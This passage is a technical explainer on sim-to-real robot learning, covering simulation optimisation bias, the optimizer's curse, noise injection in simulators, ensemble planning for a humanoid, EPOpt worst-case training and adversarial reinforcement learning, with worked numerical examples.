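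Both proofs above come from *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs* (Mak, Morton and Wood, 1999). A stochastic program is an optimisation problem in which some quantities are random and the decision must be made before they are known. The paper's examples include positioning a fleet of trucks before the day's orders arrive and expanding a telephone network before demand is known. The network problem had 86 random quantities and about 10⁷⁰ possible outcomes, so Mak, Morton and Wood could only sample them. They minimised costs, which reverses the inequalities, and attributed the over-optimism to "inside information" about which outcomes will occur. With a single sampled outcome, their result reduces to Albert Madansky's older "wait-and-see" bound, the average cost for someone who can see the outcome before deciding, which is 0 m for the catapult.

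Mak and colleagues used the bias to estimate a proposed solution's optimality gap, which is how far it falls short of the true optimum. The true optimum of a large problem is unknown, but the average of several sampled optima is, in expectation, at least as good, so comparing the proposed solution with that average gives a cautious estimate of the gap. Their theorems require the true best solution for each sample, but they do not require the problem to be smooth or to have a single peak, which matters for neural-network policies.

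Smith and Winkler gave the effect its best-known name, the optimizer's curse. In their illustration, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Optimizer’s curse*, an analyst picks the highest of three estimates for alternatives that are all worth zero. As with the equally good policies in the earlier example, the winning estimate is too high on average. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, this expected disappointment is 0.85. It is smaller when the true values are further apart, because luck then decides the choice less often, but it falls more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the wrong figures to an error in their simulation model. At a separation of one standard deviation, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 they had printed.

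People know about the bias but still don't correct for it. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) collected 55 papers on data-driven decisions published in *Management Science* over the past decade. All but two evaluated a decision rule using a model estimated from data, a method known to overstate the rule's benefits because of this bias.

### What the figure of 0.911 metres measures

For 30 sampled planets, Muratore and colleagues report an SOB of about 0.911 m. Averaging the bias over all 31 possible numbers of Venuses in the sample, weighted by probability, gives the same figure. They interpret it to mean that the best policy for those 30 domains will, in reality, produce a shot 0.911 m higher, but they don't specify what it is higher than.

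If "higher" means higher than the prediction, the reported figure is only half of the correct one. The prediction averages 29.2 m and the actual height averages 31.1 m, and the difference between the unrounded values is 1.83 m. The SOB covers only the part of this difference between the prediction and the best achievable mean of 30.1 m. If "higher" means higher than the best achievable mean, the correct quantity is the optimality gap of the sampled optimum, which is 0.916 m. The reported figure is close to that, but it is the value of the SOB.

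The SOB and the gap are so close because the catapult's height curves are parabolas. With many samples, the curve for the sample and the curve for the whole distribution have nearly the same curvature, and their lowest points are a small distance d apart. θₙ is therefore better than θ* by about 158.8d² on the sample, and worse by the same amount over the whole distribution. Averaged over samples, the first difference is the SOB and the second is the gap. At 30 planets, d is typically about 7.6 cm, which gives 158.8 · 0.076², or about 0.92 m.

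Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, derived a general formula for the whole shortfall when the objective is smooth and the sample large. With one adjustable number, as in the catapult, it is

shortfall ≈ (average squared slope at θ*) / (curvature at θ* × n)

The slope is how fast the height changes with the setting on one planet. At θ* it is about 201 on Mars and −86 on Venus. These slopes cancel in the weighted average, but their squares do not. The average of the squares is about 17,300 and the curvature of the mean height is 318, so the shortfall is about 54.5/n. For 30 planets this approximation gives 1.82 m, and the exact value is 1.83 m. For one planet it gives 54.5 m, and the exact value is 63.8 m.

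When a policy has several adjustable numbers, the formula adds up a contribution for each independent direction in which the policy can change, so more flexible policies tend to have a larger bias. A network with 450 weights can adapt to its sample in far more ways than a catapult with one setting. The formula doesn't apply directly to the network, because it assumes that performance curves downward in every direction from the optimum, and many changes to a network's weights leave its behaviour the same.

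When samples are small or the choice is among a few separate options, the SOB and the gap can differ greatly. Smith and Winkler's three worthless alternatives have an SOB of 0.85 and a gap of zero, because all three are equally good. The thousand equally good policies in the earlier example also have a gap of zero, despite the winner's inflated score. A large SOB means the prediction is too high, but it doesn't by itself show that the chosen policy is poor.

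### One name for two quantities

The literature uses the name "SOB" for both quantities, so a reader who finds a numerical SOB has to check which paper it comes from. In *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment* (2018), Muratore, Treede and colleagues define the "SOB at a solution candidate" as J(θ*) − J(θᶜ). Their 2019 paper calls this the optimality gap and reserves "SOB" for the difference between the expected sampled optimum and the true optimum. It also renames the bound used in the stopping rule, from an upper confidence bound on the SOB to an upper confidence bound on the optimality gap (UCBOG), but its abstract still describes the stopping rule as using an estimator of the SOB.

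As a candidate improves during training, its optimality gap falls but the SOB stays the same. The SOB is defined without reference to any candidate and depends on the distribution of domains, the number of domains sampled, and the range of policies available.

The estimated optimality gap connects the two. It compares the candidate with the best policy for a sample of n domains, on that sample:

Ĝₙ(θᶜ) = max Ĵₙ(θ) − Ĵₙ(θᶜ)

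Averaged over samples, this equals the true gap plus the SOB. The catapult confirms it for one sampled planet, with heights in metres:

| Candidate setting | Average estimated gap | True gap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 118.4 | 88.2 | 30.1 |
| 1.5 | 40.4 | 10.3 | 30.1 |
| 1.245 | 30.1 | 0.0 | 30.1 |

The difference is the SOB in every row, even for the perfect candidate.

This relation implies that if the average estimated gap is small, the true gap and the SOB must both be small, since neither can be negative. Getting the average that small requires a good candidate and enough domains, which is one reason SPOTA increases the number of domains from round to round. Muratore and colleagues also conclude that reducing the estimated gap reduces the SOB, but that doesn't follow, since moving from the first row to the last cuts the estimated gap by 88 m without changing the SOB.

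An estimate of this kind is guaranteed to be at least as large as the true gap only on average. Muratore and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the estimate cannot fall below the true gap, but a candidate of 1.5 tested on a sample containing only Venus has an estimated gap of zero and a true gap of 10.3 m. With one sampled planet, this happens 70% of the time. The 2019 paper corrects the claim, noting that the estimate can be too low in individual runs.

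The other condition is that the test domains must be independent of the candidate. In the 2019 paper's version of the catapult, an imperfect optimiser misses the sampled optimum by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the 30 planets used to find the candidate are also used to judge it, the estimated gap averages 3.6 m and the true gap 4.5 m, so the estimate is now too low. Muratore and colleagues describe this procedure but report an estimated gap larger than the true one, 4.97 m compared with 4.23 m. Those figures fit candidates drawn independently of the test planets much better, so their calculation may have differed from their description.

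### An error that every simulator shares

The real robot appears nowhere in the definition of the SOB. Both of its terms are scores in simulators, one averaged over a sample and the other over the distribution that the sample came from. Writing R(θ) for a policy's average return on the real machine, the full overestimate is

Ĵₙ(θₙ) − R(θₙ) = [Ĵₙ(θₙ) − J(θₙ)] + [J(θₙ) − R(θₙ)]

On average, the first bracket is the SOB plus the gap, and in a problem like the catapult it shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. The second bracket is the simulators' error for the chosen policy, and drawing more of the same simulators does not correct it.

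The simplest such error is a distribution that leaves out the real domain. Suppose the traveller's simulators all represent Mars. Every sample leads to a setting of 0.5 and a predicted height of 0 m, so the SOB and the optimality gap are both zero. But if the planet is Venus, the catapult throws the traveller 169 m into the air.

Widening the distribution would fix that case, but not a structural error. Suppose the simulators cover both planets in the right proportions, but the real catapult has a second spring missing from the model, slack at θ = 0 and with a stiffness of 500 N/m. It adds 500θ²/(2mg) to the height of every flight. No values of g, k and x in the original formula can reproduce this, because that formula always gives a height of zero at some setting, and two springs with different slack positions never do. A traveller with unlimited simulated planets picks θ = 1.245, where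 the SOB and optimality gap are both zero and the predicted mean height is 30.1 m. The actual mean is 92.1 m. Choosing θ = 0.995 would lower the actual mean to 79.6 m, but that setting looks worse in every large sample of simulated planets.

A shared error can make the SOB smaller, because the bias comes from domains that favour different policies. If all the simulators of the ball balancer omitted backlash, holding the ball still with tiny alternating voltages might be the best policy in nearly all of them, whatever the ball's mass or the friction. Every sample of domains would then produce much the same policy with much the same score, so the SOB would be close to zero, but the policy could still fail on the real device.

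In the 2019 paper, Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that their assessment assumes the distribution of simulators covers the target, which nobody can guarantee for a real machine. They know of no way to estimate how well a policy will transfer to a domain from an unknown distribution. The assumption can fail even between two simulators. In 2018 Muratore and colleagues trained policies in one physics engine, Vortex, and tested them in another, Bullet. They pointed out that the two engines process quantities such as friction coefficients differently, so the same numbers no longer describe the same domain. According to the textbook chapter on randomisation in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), the method can help when the real system lies within or near the variations used in training, but there is no guarantee for arbitrary conditions.

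He and Xu report that randomising the dynamics was not enough to get a simulation-trained quadruped robot walking on real hardware. All the simulators shared an error in the motor model, so the engineers first had to improve that model, and then randomised only the remaining uncertainty.

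## From added noise to a set of models: a wheeled robot and a small humanoid

Long before roboticists trained controllers on sets of simulators, they tried adding random noise to the sensors and motors of a single simulator. A behaviour that needs an exact sensor reading then fails too often for the search to select it. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested how much noise a simulator should have. Muratore and colleagues describe this work as arguably the first transfer of a controller from simulation to a real robot, although the 1995 paper lists several earlier attempts, with mixed results.

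### Too little noise and too much

The robot was a Khepera, a cylinder 5.8 cm across with two wheels and eight infrared sensors that detect nearby objects or, in another mode, light. Jakobi and colleagues measured how the real sensors and motors behaved and fitted the simulator's equations to the measurements. They then evolved small neural networks for two tasks. In one, the robot had to cover as much ground as possible in a 50 cm square arena without hitting four cardboard cylinders. In the other, it had to drive to a desk lamp.

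For each task they ran the evolution five times with no noise, five times with the amount of noise measured on the real robot, and five times with double that amount. They ran the resulting 30 controllers on the real Khepera and marked each out of ten, both for how well it behaved in simulation and for how closely its real behaviour matched. The average marks were:

| Noise in the simulator | Quality, obstacles | Quality, lamp | Match, obstacles | Match, lamp |
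|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Across both tasks, the match scores average 7.9 with realistic noise, 5.9 with no noise and 6.1 with double the realistic noise. With ten controllers at each level, realistic noise leads each of the other two by about 2.5 to 3 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the scores were the researchers' own subjective judgements.

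Two of the failures show how controllers evolved to depend on the wrong noise level in the simulator. In simulation, one controller evolved without noise always turned the robot exactly 90 degrees. This took the robot repeatedly around the arena without a collision, so it never needed to sense anything on one side. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off the circuit and hit objects on its blind side.

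The other controller, which came from the simulator with double noise, used two light sensors to look for the lamp. Each sensor drove the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors were lit too weakly to drive both wheels at once. In simulation, the extra noise occasionally pushed both readings over the threshold together, and the robot moved forward. The real robot jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed away into the rear wall.

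A rough calculation shows why doubling the noise matters so much here. Suppose a reading has to rise by two standard deviations of the real noise to cross the threshold. With real noise, one sensor crosses it in 2.3% of readings and both cross it together in 0.05%, or about once every three minutes at the simulator's ten readings a second. With double the noise, the threshold is only one standard deviation away, so one sensor crosses it in 16% of readings and both in 2.5%, or about once every four seconds. In a 20-second trial, the controller would usually get several pushes in simulation and almost none in reality.

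This calculation treats the noise in the two sensors as independent, which was the standard assumption. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality*, found that the responses of some groups of real sensors are highly correlated, and that controllers transferred better when the simulator included this correlation. So a simulator can get the correlation of the noise wrong as well as the amount.

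### Making the simulator's errors unreliable

The lamp-seeking controller could rely on the extra noise because it was there in every trial. Jakobi (1997) concluded in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* that the simulator should vary between trials as well as within them. A controller's score is its average over several trials, so relying on a feature that differs each time is a poor strategy.

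Jakobi's method divides the simulator into two parts. The "base set" contains the few interactions between robot and surroundings that the task needs, such as how the wheels respond to commands. Everything else is an "implementation aspect", which has no reliable counterpart in reality. The engineer varies the implementation aspects so widely from trial to trial that no controller that relies on them can score well every time. The engineer also varies the base set slightly, so that controllers learn to tolerate modest errors in it. The hypothesis is that for simulations built this way, "it does not matter how inaccurate or incomplete they are", and that any controller that reliably scores well in them will still work on the robot.

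Jakobi tried this on a Khepera in a T-shaped maze. The robot passed a light on its left or right and had to turn to the same side at the junction. The simulator, about 300 lines of code, contained no junction. It moved the robot along an endless corridor, then abruptly transferred it to the middle of a second corridor, rotated by 90 degrees so that it faced the wall. In the real maze, the opening to the first corridor would now be behind the robot, but in the simulator there was solid wall. Whenever the infrared sensors pointed at that stretch of wall, the program therefore returned high values in some trials, low values in others and random ones in the rest. A controller that used those readings to choose its turn would have failed in many trials.

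The simulation also varied the corridor width from 13 to 23 cm, the length of the lit section, the starting angle, and the response of the sensors and wheels. After about four hours of computing, equivalent to 17 months of real trials, Jakobi put an evolved network on the robot. The robot took the correct turn in all 60 trials, including 20 in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in training.

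A harder test used a camera on a gantry, which moved like a wheeled robot and had to approach a white triangle and avoid a white square while overhead lamps flashed at different frequencies. Controllers that had evolved on the real gantry in steady light failed completely under the flashing lamps. Jakobi's simulator returned a brightness between 0 and 13 for a pixel pointing at a black wall and between 14 and 15 for one pointing at a white shape, without modelling the lamps. The way the values varied within those ranges changed from trial to trial, and pixels pointing at the floor or ceiling could return any value. The controller evolved in this simulator reached the triangle in 195 of 200 real trials.

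These strong results depend on the engineer's list of implementation aspects being complete. Jakobi admits that such aspects can be hard to spot, and that controllers become independent of an aspect only if its different versions have nothing in common. Too much variation also makes the task impossible to learn. In the gantry experiment, the kind of network that earlier researchers had used failed repeatedly, and Jakobi had to replace it. The hypothesis is difficult to refute, because a defender can blame any failed transfer on too little variation. Jakobi presents it as a method to judge by its usefulness.

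### One plan for ten humanoids

According to Muratore and colleagues, recent methods differ from these early ones mainly in changing the simulator's parameters directly. Jakobi had already varied some parameters, but in programs written for a single task. *Ensemble-CIO* (Mordatch, Lowrey and Todorov, 2015) used the general physics engine MuJoCo and a more demanding robot, the 2.8 kg humanoid Darwin-OP, which has 20 motorised joints.

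Their method plans one motion in advance, such as a few steps forward, rather than learning a policy by trial and error. The planner, contact-invariant optimisation (CIO), searches for the robot's positions and the contact forces on its body together, so nobody has to specify when each foot should touch the ground. It outputs a series of target joint angles, and the motors pull the joints towards them like the damped springs described earlier.

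Instead of planning for a single model, Mordatch and colleagues made ten with slightly different bodies and planned for all of them at once. The search minimises

cost = (1/10) Σᵢ Σₜ [cᵢ(t) + ½ ‖rᵢ(t) − r̄(t)‖²]

where i runs over the ten models and t over the moments of the motion. The term cᵢ(t) penalises model i for violating the laws of motion, moving jerkily or ending in the wrong place. The list rᵢ(t) contains the target angles that would make model i carry out its own version of the motion, and r̄(t) is the average of those lists over the ten models. The second term therefore penalises disagreement. If one model needs a knee target of 30° and another needs 40°, both are under pressure to change their steps until the same target suits them. The real robot receives only the average, r̄(t).

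Without the second term, the search would produce ten unrelated plans, each fitted to one model. The researchers also considered making the models share a path or motor forces, but robots with different masses cannot all follow exactly the same path, and the same forces would make some of them fall. Shared targets let each model move a little differently, because the spring pulls harder when a joint lags further behind its target.

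They varied three properties:

- the mass of each limb, by 20%
- the position of each limb's centre of mass, by 20% of the limb's size
- the position of the 23 points where the body could touch the ground, by about 5 mm

Ten models cannot cover so many combinations, so Mordatch and colleagues chose to vary properties that mattered for balance and that they had probably measured badly. They did not vary the motor properties, because they had measured one motor carefully and expected feedback to correct small errors.

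The team tested the robot on walking forwards, walking sideways and turning by 90°. For each task, they compared plans made with one model and plans made with ten, with and without an extra feedback loop that adjusted the targets when the joints strayed from the plan. They ran 20 trials of each combination, or 240 in all. With ten models and the extra feedback, the robot stayed upright in 90% of forward walks, 95% of sideways walks and 80% of turns. It also got up from the floor in informal trials, but its control board failed before the team could measure how often it succeeded.

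The single-model plans often kept the robot upright too, but it shuffled on the spot with its feet slipping and made little progress. Comparing falls alone would therefore be misleading. Extra feedback improved the ten-model plans but made the single-model plans worse, causing more falls. The researchers suspect that the single-model plan and its corrections shared the same errors, which then built up.

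The gaits also differed. With a plan made from one model, the robot took a few long steps, landed on its heel and swung its foot just above the floor. With a plan made from ten, it took more and shorter steps, lifted its feet higher and put them down flat, which was safer but somewhat less efficient. A foot that clears the ground by a few millimetres is safe only if the model has the bottom of the foot in exactly the right place, and the contact points varied across the ten models. Mordatch (2015), in *Automated Discovery and Learning of Complex Movement Behaviors*, describes the single-model gaits as riskier but arguably closer to how people walk.

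The experiment doesn't show which variation helped. The slipping suggests that the single-model plans relied too much on friction, yet all ten models had the same friction coefficient. Perhaps the more cautious steps also needed less grip. Mordatch, Mishra and colleagues later approached the same problem differently, with a low-level controller that learns a local model of the real robot's motion as it runs (*Combining Model-Based Policy Search with Online Model Learning*, 2016).

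### Three fingers and a wrong mass

Nobody knew exactly how the Darwin-OP model was wrong. In *Reinforcement learning for non-prehensile manipulation*, Lowrey, Kolev and colleagues (2018) deliberately introduced a known error into their own model. They used three small robot arms as fingers to push a cylinder around a table without gripping it. The policy was a linear rule that turned 36 measurements into nine motor torques.

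The team first identified the system by recording the real arms moving and pushing, then adjusting the simulator's parameters until it reproduced the recordings. The cylinder weighed 0.34 kg. They trained one policy with this mass, another with 0.4 kg, and a third on an ensemble whose masses averaged 0.4 kg with a standard deviation of 0.03 kg. The true mass was two standard deviations below that average, so only about 2% of the ensemble's cylinders were as light as the real one.

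Each policy then had to make the cylinder follow a target that spiralled outwards and went once round a circle, all in four seconds. The average distance from the target over ten runs was:

| Training mass | Simulator with correct mass | Real fingers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 kg | 2.10 cm | 2.33 cm |
| 0.4 kg | 2.65 cm | 3.40 cm |
| 0.4 kg on average, varied | 2.15 cm | 2.52 cm |

The wrong mass added 1.07 cm to the error on the real fingers, and varying the mass removed 0.88 cm of that, or about four fifths. Some error is unavoidable because the cylinder always lags behind a moving target.

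The simulated tests used the correct mass, so the first column already includes the harm from training with the wrong one. Moving to the real fingers added another 0.75 cm for the policy trained at 0.4 kg, but only 0.37 cm for the ensemble policy and 0.23 cm for the policy trained with the correct mass. Lowrey and colleagues suggest that a policy trained on one specific model overfits to it, so even small further differences hurt its performance. The results fit this explanation, but the comparison covered only one policy of each kind and one property, the mass. All three policies had also trained with slightly varied arm positions, so none came from a completely fixed simulator.

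Careful measurement still gave the best result. The experiment supports using an ensemble to protect against a bad measurement, but it can't show whether an ensemble centred on the correct mass would have done even better.

### Why exploits lose on average

A made-up example with two models shows how an ensemble removes an exploit. Suppose a humanoid can either lift its feet properly or skim them along the ground to save effort. In model A the feet are slightly too short, so skimming works. In model B they are slightly longer, and the robot trips. The returns are:

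| Gait | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Skimming | 130 | 40 | 85 |

Training on model A alone selects skimming, which scores 130 against 100 for lifting, but training on both models selects lifting, which scores 100 against 85 for skimming. The engineer doesn't have to know which model is closer to the real robot, or even that skimming is possible, as long as the models give it different scores. If the real robot resembles model A, however, training on both rules out a gait that would have worked.

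Disagreement among the models stops a policy from exploiting an error only if the losses outweigh the gains. Skimming gains 30 in models where it works and loses 60 where it doesn't, so it gains on average if it works in more than two thirds of them. The EPOpt algorithm trains only on the models where the policy does worst, which would rule out skimming even then.

A small sample can also contain too many models of one kind. Suppose skimming works in half of all the models the engineer might draw. The probability that it has the best average score is then 50% with one sampled model, 25% with two, 17% with ten and 2% with thirty. This effect is behind the earlier proof that simulation optimisation bias cannot grow as the number of domains increases.

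The calculation assumes that the robot walks the same way in both models. A policy with sensors and memory might detect which model it is in, then skim in A and lift its feet in B. It would average 115 and beat both fixed gaits. If the real robot's first few steps resembled walking in model A, the policy would start skimming, whether or not that was safe.

Averaging doesn't help when all the models share an error, as with the spring missing from every catapult model. Suppose model B's feet are also too short, though less so, and skimming earns 120 in it. The average becomes 125, and training on both models selects skimming, as training on A did. If the real robot trips, it gets 40. Darwin-OP's ensemble could have failed this way. According to Mordatch, the simulator left out the play in the gears and the small errors that the motors are designed to leave uncorrected to reduce wear. A plan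 that needed perfectly tight joints would have kept its advantage in all ten models.

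## Training on the worst simulators: EPOpt

Training on the average return still selects the skimming gait if it works in enough of the models, even though the robot trips in the rest. To prevent this, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) proposed in *EPOpt* to train the policy only on the cases where it does worst.

### Averaging the worst returns

EPOpt, short for Ensemble Policy Optimization, replaces the average return with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst fraction ε of cases. For a policy with weights θ,

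CVaR_ε(θ) = E_ξ[J(θ, ξ) | J(θ, ξ) ≤ Q_ε(θ)]

where J(θ, ξ) is the policy's average return in domain ξ, as before, and Q_ε(θ) is the cut-off that a fraction ε of the domains do not exceed. Suppose a bold policy and a cautious one earn these returns in ten equally likely domains, sorted from worst to best:

| Policy | Returns | Average | CVaR for ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 40, 55, 90, 100, 105, 110, 115, 120, 130, 135 | 100 | 47.5 |
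| Cautious | 80, 84, 88, 90, 92, 94, 95, 97, 99, 101 | 92 | 82 |

With ε = 0.2, CVaR averages only the two lowest returns, which gives (40 + 55)/2 = 47.5 for the bold policy and (80 + 84)/2 = 82 for the cautious one. Training on the worst fifth would therefore choose the cautious policy, while average training would choose the bold one. Setting ε = 1 gives the ordinary average, and as ε approaches zero only the worst domain counts.

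The cut-off Q is called the value at risk. For the bold policy it is 55. If the lowest return fell from 40 to −100, the value at risk would still be 55, but the CVaR would drop to −22.5 because it also depends on how low the worst returns are.

Small samples make the CVaR look too good, even if nobody has tuned the policy on them. Suppose an engineer draws five of the bold policy's ten domains at random, with repeats allowed. The worst fifth is then just the lowest of the five returns. About a third of such samples contain neither of the two bad domains, and the lowest return averages about 63 across all samples, well above the true CVaR of 47.5. Choosing the policy on the same five domains would add simulation optimisation bias. A good worst-case score on a few simulators is therefore even less trustworthy than a good average.

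### One round of training

Rajeswaran and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing many new domains in every round:

1. Draw 240 sets of domain parameters from the chosen distribution.
2. Run the current policy for one trial of up to 1,000 steps in each.
3. Find the return that separates the worst fraction ε of the trials from the rest.
4. Discard the better trials. With ε = 0.1, this leaves 24.
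5. Update the policy on the remaining trials and start again.

Any policy-search algorithm that learns from batches of trials can do the update. The researchers used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that limits how far one update can change the policy.

Using a small ε from the start made learning unstable, because an untrained policy needs to find good behaviour before it can repeat it, and step 4 discards the best trials. In the experiments that compared values of ε, training therefore used all the trials for the first 100 rounds and only the worst fraction for the next 100. The update also needs a baseline, an estimate of the expected return, so that it can reinforce trials that score above it and discourage those that score below. EPOpt fits this baseline to the retained trials only. Without a baseline, performance dropped very quickly once the worst-case phase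 began.

EPOpt differs slightly from the definition of CVaR above, which ranks domains by their average return, because it ranks individual trials. A trial can be among the worst 24 because its domain is hard or because it had an unlucky start, so the policy also trains on some trials that were only unlucky.

### A hopper and a half-cheetah

The paper tested EPOpt only in simulation, using MuJoCo both for training and for the "target" robots. The hopper is a flat, one-legged figure with three motorised joints, and the half-cheetah is a flat two-legged runner with six. Both earn reward for moving forward quickly and staying upright. The researchers drew four parameters for each from bell curves, cut off at fixed limits:

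| Parameter | Hopper: mean (limits) | Half-cheetah: mean (limits) |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 6.0 (3.0–9.0) | 6.0 (3.0–9.0) |
| Ground friction | 2.0 (1.5–2.5) | 0.5 (0.3–0.7) |
| Joint damping | 2.5 (1.0–4.0) | 1.5 (0.5–2.5) |
| Added joint inertia | 1.0 (0.5–1.5) | 0.125 (0.05–0.2) |

They then tested hopper policies on a grid of parameter settings. The returns were:

| Training | Average | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
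|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, mean parameters | 1,710 | 1,140 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
| Ensemble, ε = 1 | 3,224 | 1,060 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Ensemble, ε = 0.5 | 3,122 | 1,009 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| Ensemble, ε = 0.2 | 3,097 | 665 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| Ensemble, ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 579 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Ensemble, ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 502 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Most of the improvement in the average return came from using an ensemble, which nearly doubled it. Training on the worst tenth then lowered the average by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile. According to Rajeswaran and colleagues, a return above 2,500 roughly means that the hopper moved forward for the whole trial without falling. The policy from ordinary ensemble training scored below that in more than a quarter of the tests, and the policy trained with ε = 0.1 did so in fewer than a tenth.

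More caution did not always help. Going from ε = 0.1 to 0.05 lowered the average by another 174 points and also lowered the 10th percentile, perhaps because 12 trials are too few for a good update. ε = 0.5 did worse at the low end than plain averaging (ε = 1). These differences may be due to chance, but the difference between ε = 1 and ε = 0.1 is much larger.

A simpler test varied only the hopper's mass. Policies trained at a single mass of 3, 6 or 9 became unstable when the mass was even slightly different. A policy trained with ε = 0.1 on masses centred on 6 did well across nearly the whole range. For the half-cheetah, the paper maps performance over mass and friction, and reports that worst-case training again produced a policy that worked throughout the training distribution.

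### A missing parameter and a wrong ensemble

The researchers imitated an overlooked effect by fixing the mass at 6 in every training model and varying only friction, damping and inertia. The policy still worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when the mass varied in training. Rajeswaran and colleagues call this robustness to unmodelled effects, but it is a mild version of the problem because the training simulators already had a mass parameter and the test hopper obeyed the same equations. The experiment provides little evidence about structural errors such as missing backlash.

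Worst-case training also does not help against an error that favours the same exploit in every model. If the feet are too short in all the humanoid models, skimming beats lifting the feet even in the model where skimming does worst.

EPOpt's other component uses trials on the target robot to correct the ensemble. After each trial, the program draws candidate parameter sets and gives each a weight proportional to

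(probability of the recorded trial) × (prior probability of the candidate) / (probability of drawing the candidate)

The prior is the current ensemble distribution. The program computes the probability of the trial by multiplying, across its steps, the probabilities that a simulator with those parameters would move from each recorded state to the next, given the recorded action. It then fits a new distribution to the weighted candidates, and EPOpt trains the policy on simulators drawn from it.

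The researchers tried this on a hopper whose mass and friction were far from the values likely under the initial ensemble. Five trials on the target were enough to reach a return above 2,500, and 11 were enough to learn a good policy. They estimate that TRPO would have needed more than 20,000 trials to learn on the target from random weights.

A few trials are enough because the method multiplies probabilities over all the recorded steps. If each step is 1% more probable with a mass of 9 than with a mass of 6, a trial of 1,000 steps is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times more probable with a mass of 9. The same multiplication can produce false confidence if the real robot has physics that no candidate includes. The weights will still concentrate on the least wrong candidate, and the ensemble will narrow around it as though it were right. This experiment did not test that case, because its target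 was itself a MuJoCo hopper, so a correct mass and friction existed. The method also needs much more computation as the number of parameters grows, since it has to sample all their combinations.

### What caution costs

Worst-case training gives up return in ordinary domains to do better in hard ones, and how much it gives up depends on the extremes the engineer includes. Suppose a normal walk earns 100 on ordinary floors and 20 on ice, while a slow shuffle earns 60 on both. If 2% of the simulators have icy floors, the walk averages 84 over its worst tenth of simulators, and training with ε = 0.1 selects the walk. If the engineer widens the friction range so that 10% have icy floors, that average falls to 20, and training selects the shuffle, even for a robot that will never walk on ice. Ordinary training selects the walk in both cases, because its average over all the simulators only falls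 from 98.4 to 92, which is still well above 60.

Impossible domains do more harm. If no policy can stand up in a tenth of the simulators, EPOpt with ε = 0.1 may base its updates on trials that every policy fails, and so learn little.

*Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) similarly says that wide parameter ranges in general lead to policies that are robust but inefficient on real systems. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes starting with a small set of possible deviations from the nominal model and expanding it as the policy improves. This makes training easier, but someone still has to decide how far to expand the set. He and Xu conclude that worst-case training is worthwhile when the target is unknown and failure has serious consequences, and that otherwise it reduces performance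 unnecessarily.

Planning for the worst case can even lead to inaction. In *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization*, Esteban, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a small pusher that had to slide a T-shaped block into position. Their controller had no trained policy and instead repeatedly generated 128 candidate command sequences, simulated each in up to 64 randomised models, and carried out the start of the best one. They ranked candidates by average, worst-case or best-case cost across the models, with 20 simulated runs for each setting. Ranking by worst-case cost generally performed worst, often left the block stalled, and got worse as the number of models grew. Ranking by best-case cost was the most effective method or close to it.

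Their explanation is that useful contact with the block is hard to find. A push with a penalty of 1 in one model and 8 and 9 in two others loses to a sequence with a penalty of 4 in all three, by worst case or by average. But the risky push may move the block closer to its goal, and the controller can plan again a moment later. This was one task with a planner that keeps correcting itself, so it doesn't refute EPOpt, but it shows that the worst-case choice can be wrong even when the ensemble allows for the kinds of errors the models have.

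### Training against an opponent

EPOpt finds hard cases by drawing many parameter values and keeping those on which the policy performs worst. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a second neural network to create hard cases. This adversary applies forces to chosen parts of the simulated robot, such as the hopper's foot, and its reward is the negative of the policy's. Training alternates between updating the policy for a while against a fixed adversary and updating the adversary against a fixed policy.

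The idea is that a modelling error acts like an extra force. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, is a force against the direction of motion, and the second spring missing from the catapult models would also count. The engineer therefore doesn't need a parameter for every possible error. But the adversary can push only where and as hard as the engineer allows, and a push on the foot doesn't imitate a delayed command or a faulty sensor well.

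Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task, all in simulation. Policies trained against an adversary coped better with changed masses and friction than those trained with plain TRPO. This robustness did not consistently reduce performance in undisturbed tests. The best adversarially trained policy scored higher on the half-cheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and on a two-legged walker (5,854 against 5,418), and slightly lower on the hopper and a swimmer.

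A strong enough adversary makes the task unlearnable. A 30 kg robot on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5 can resist a steady sideways push of at most 0.5 · 30 · 9.81, or about 147 newtons. Against a stronger push it slides whatever the policy does, so training has no better behaviour to reinforce. An adversary is also harsher than a bad parameter value, because it can push when the robot is least stable. Pinto and colleagues acknowledge the problem and limit the force. Like ε in EPOpt, this limit controls how bad the training cases are. Zero force gives ordinary training, and a higher limit gives worse cases.

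A fixed limit may not be enough, since the adversary can learn faster than the policy and push as hard as it is allowed. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, give the adversary a different objective, the ratio

(total cost to the policy) / (total squared force)

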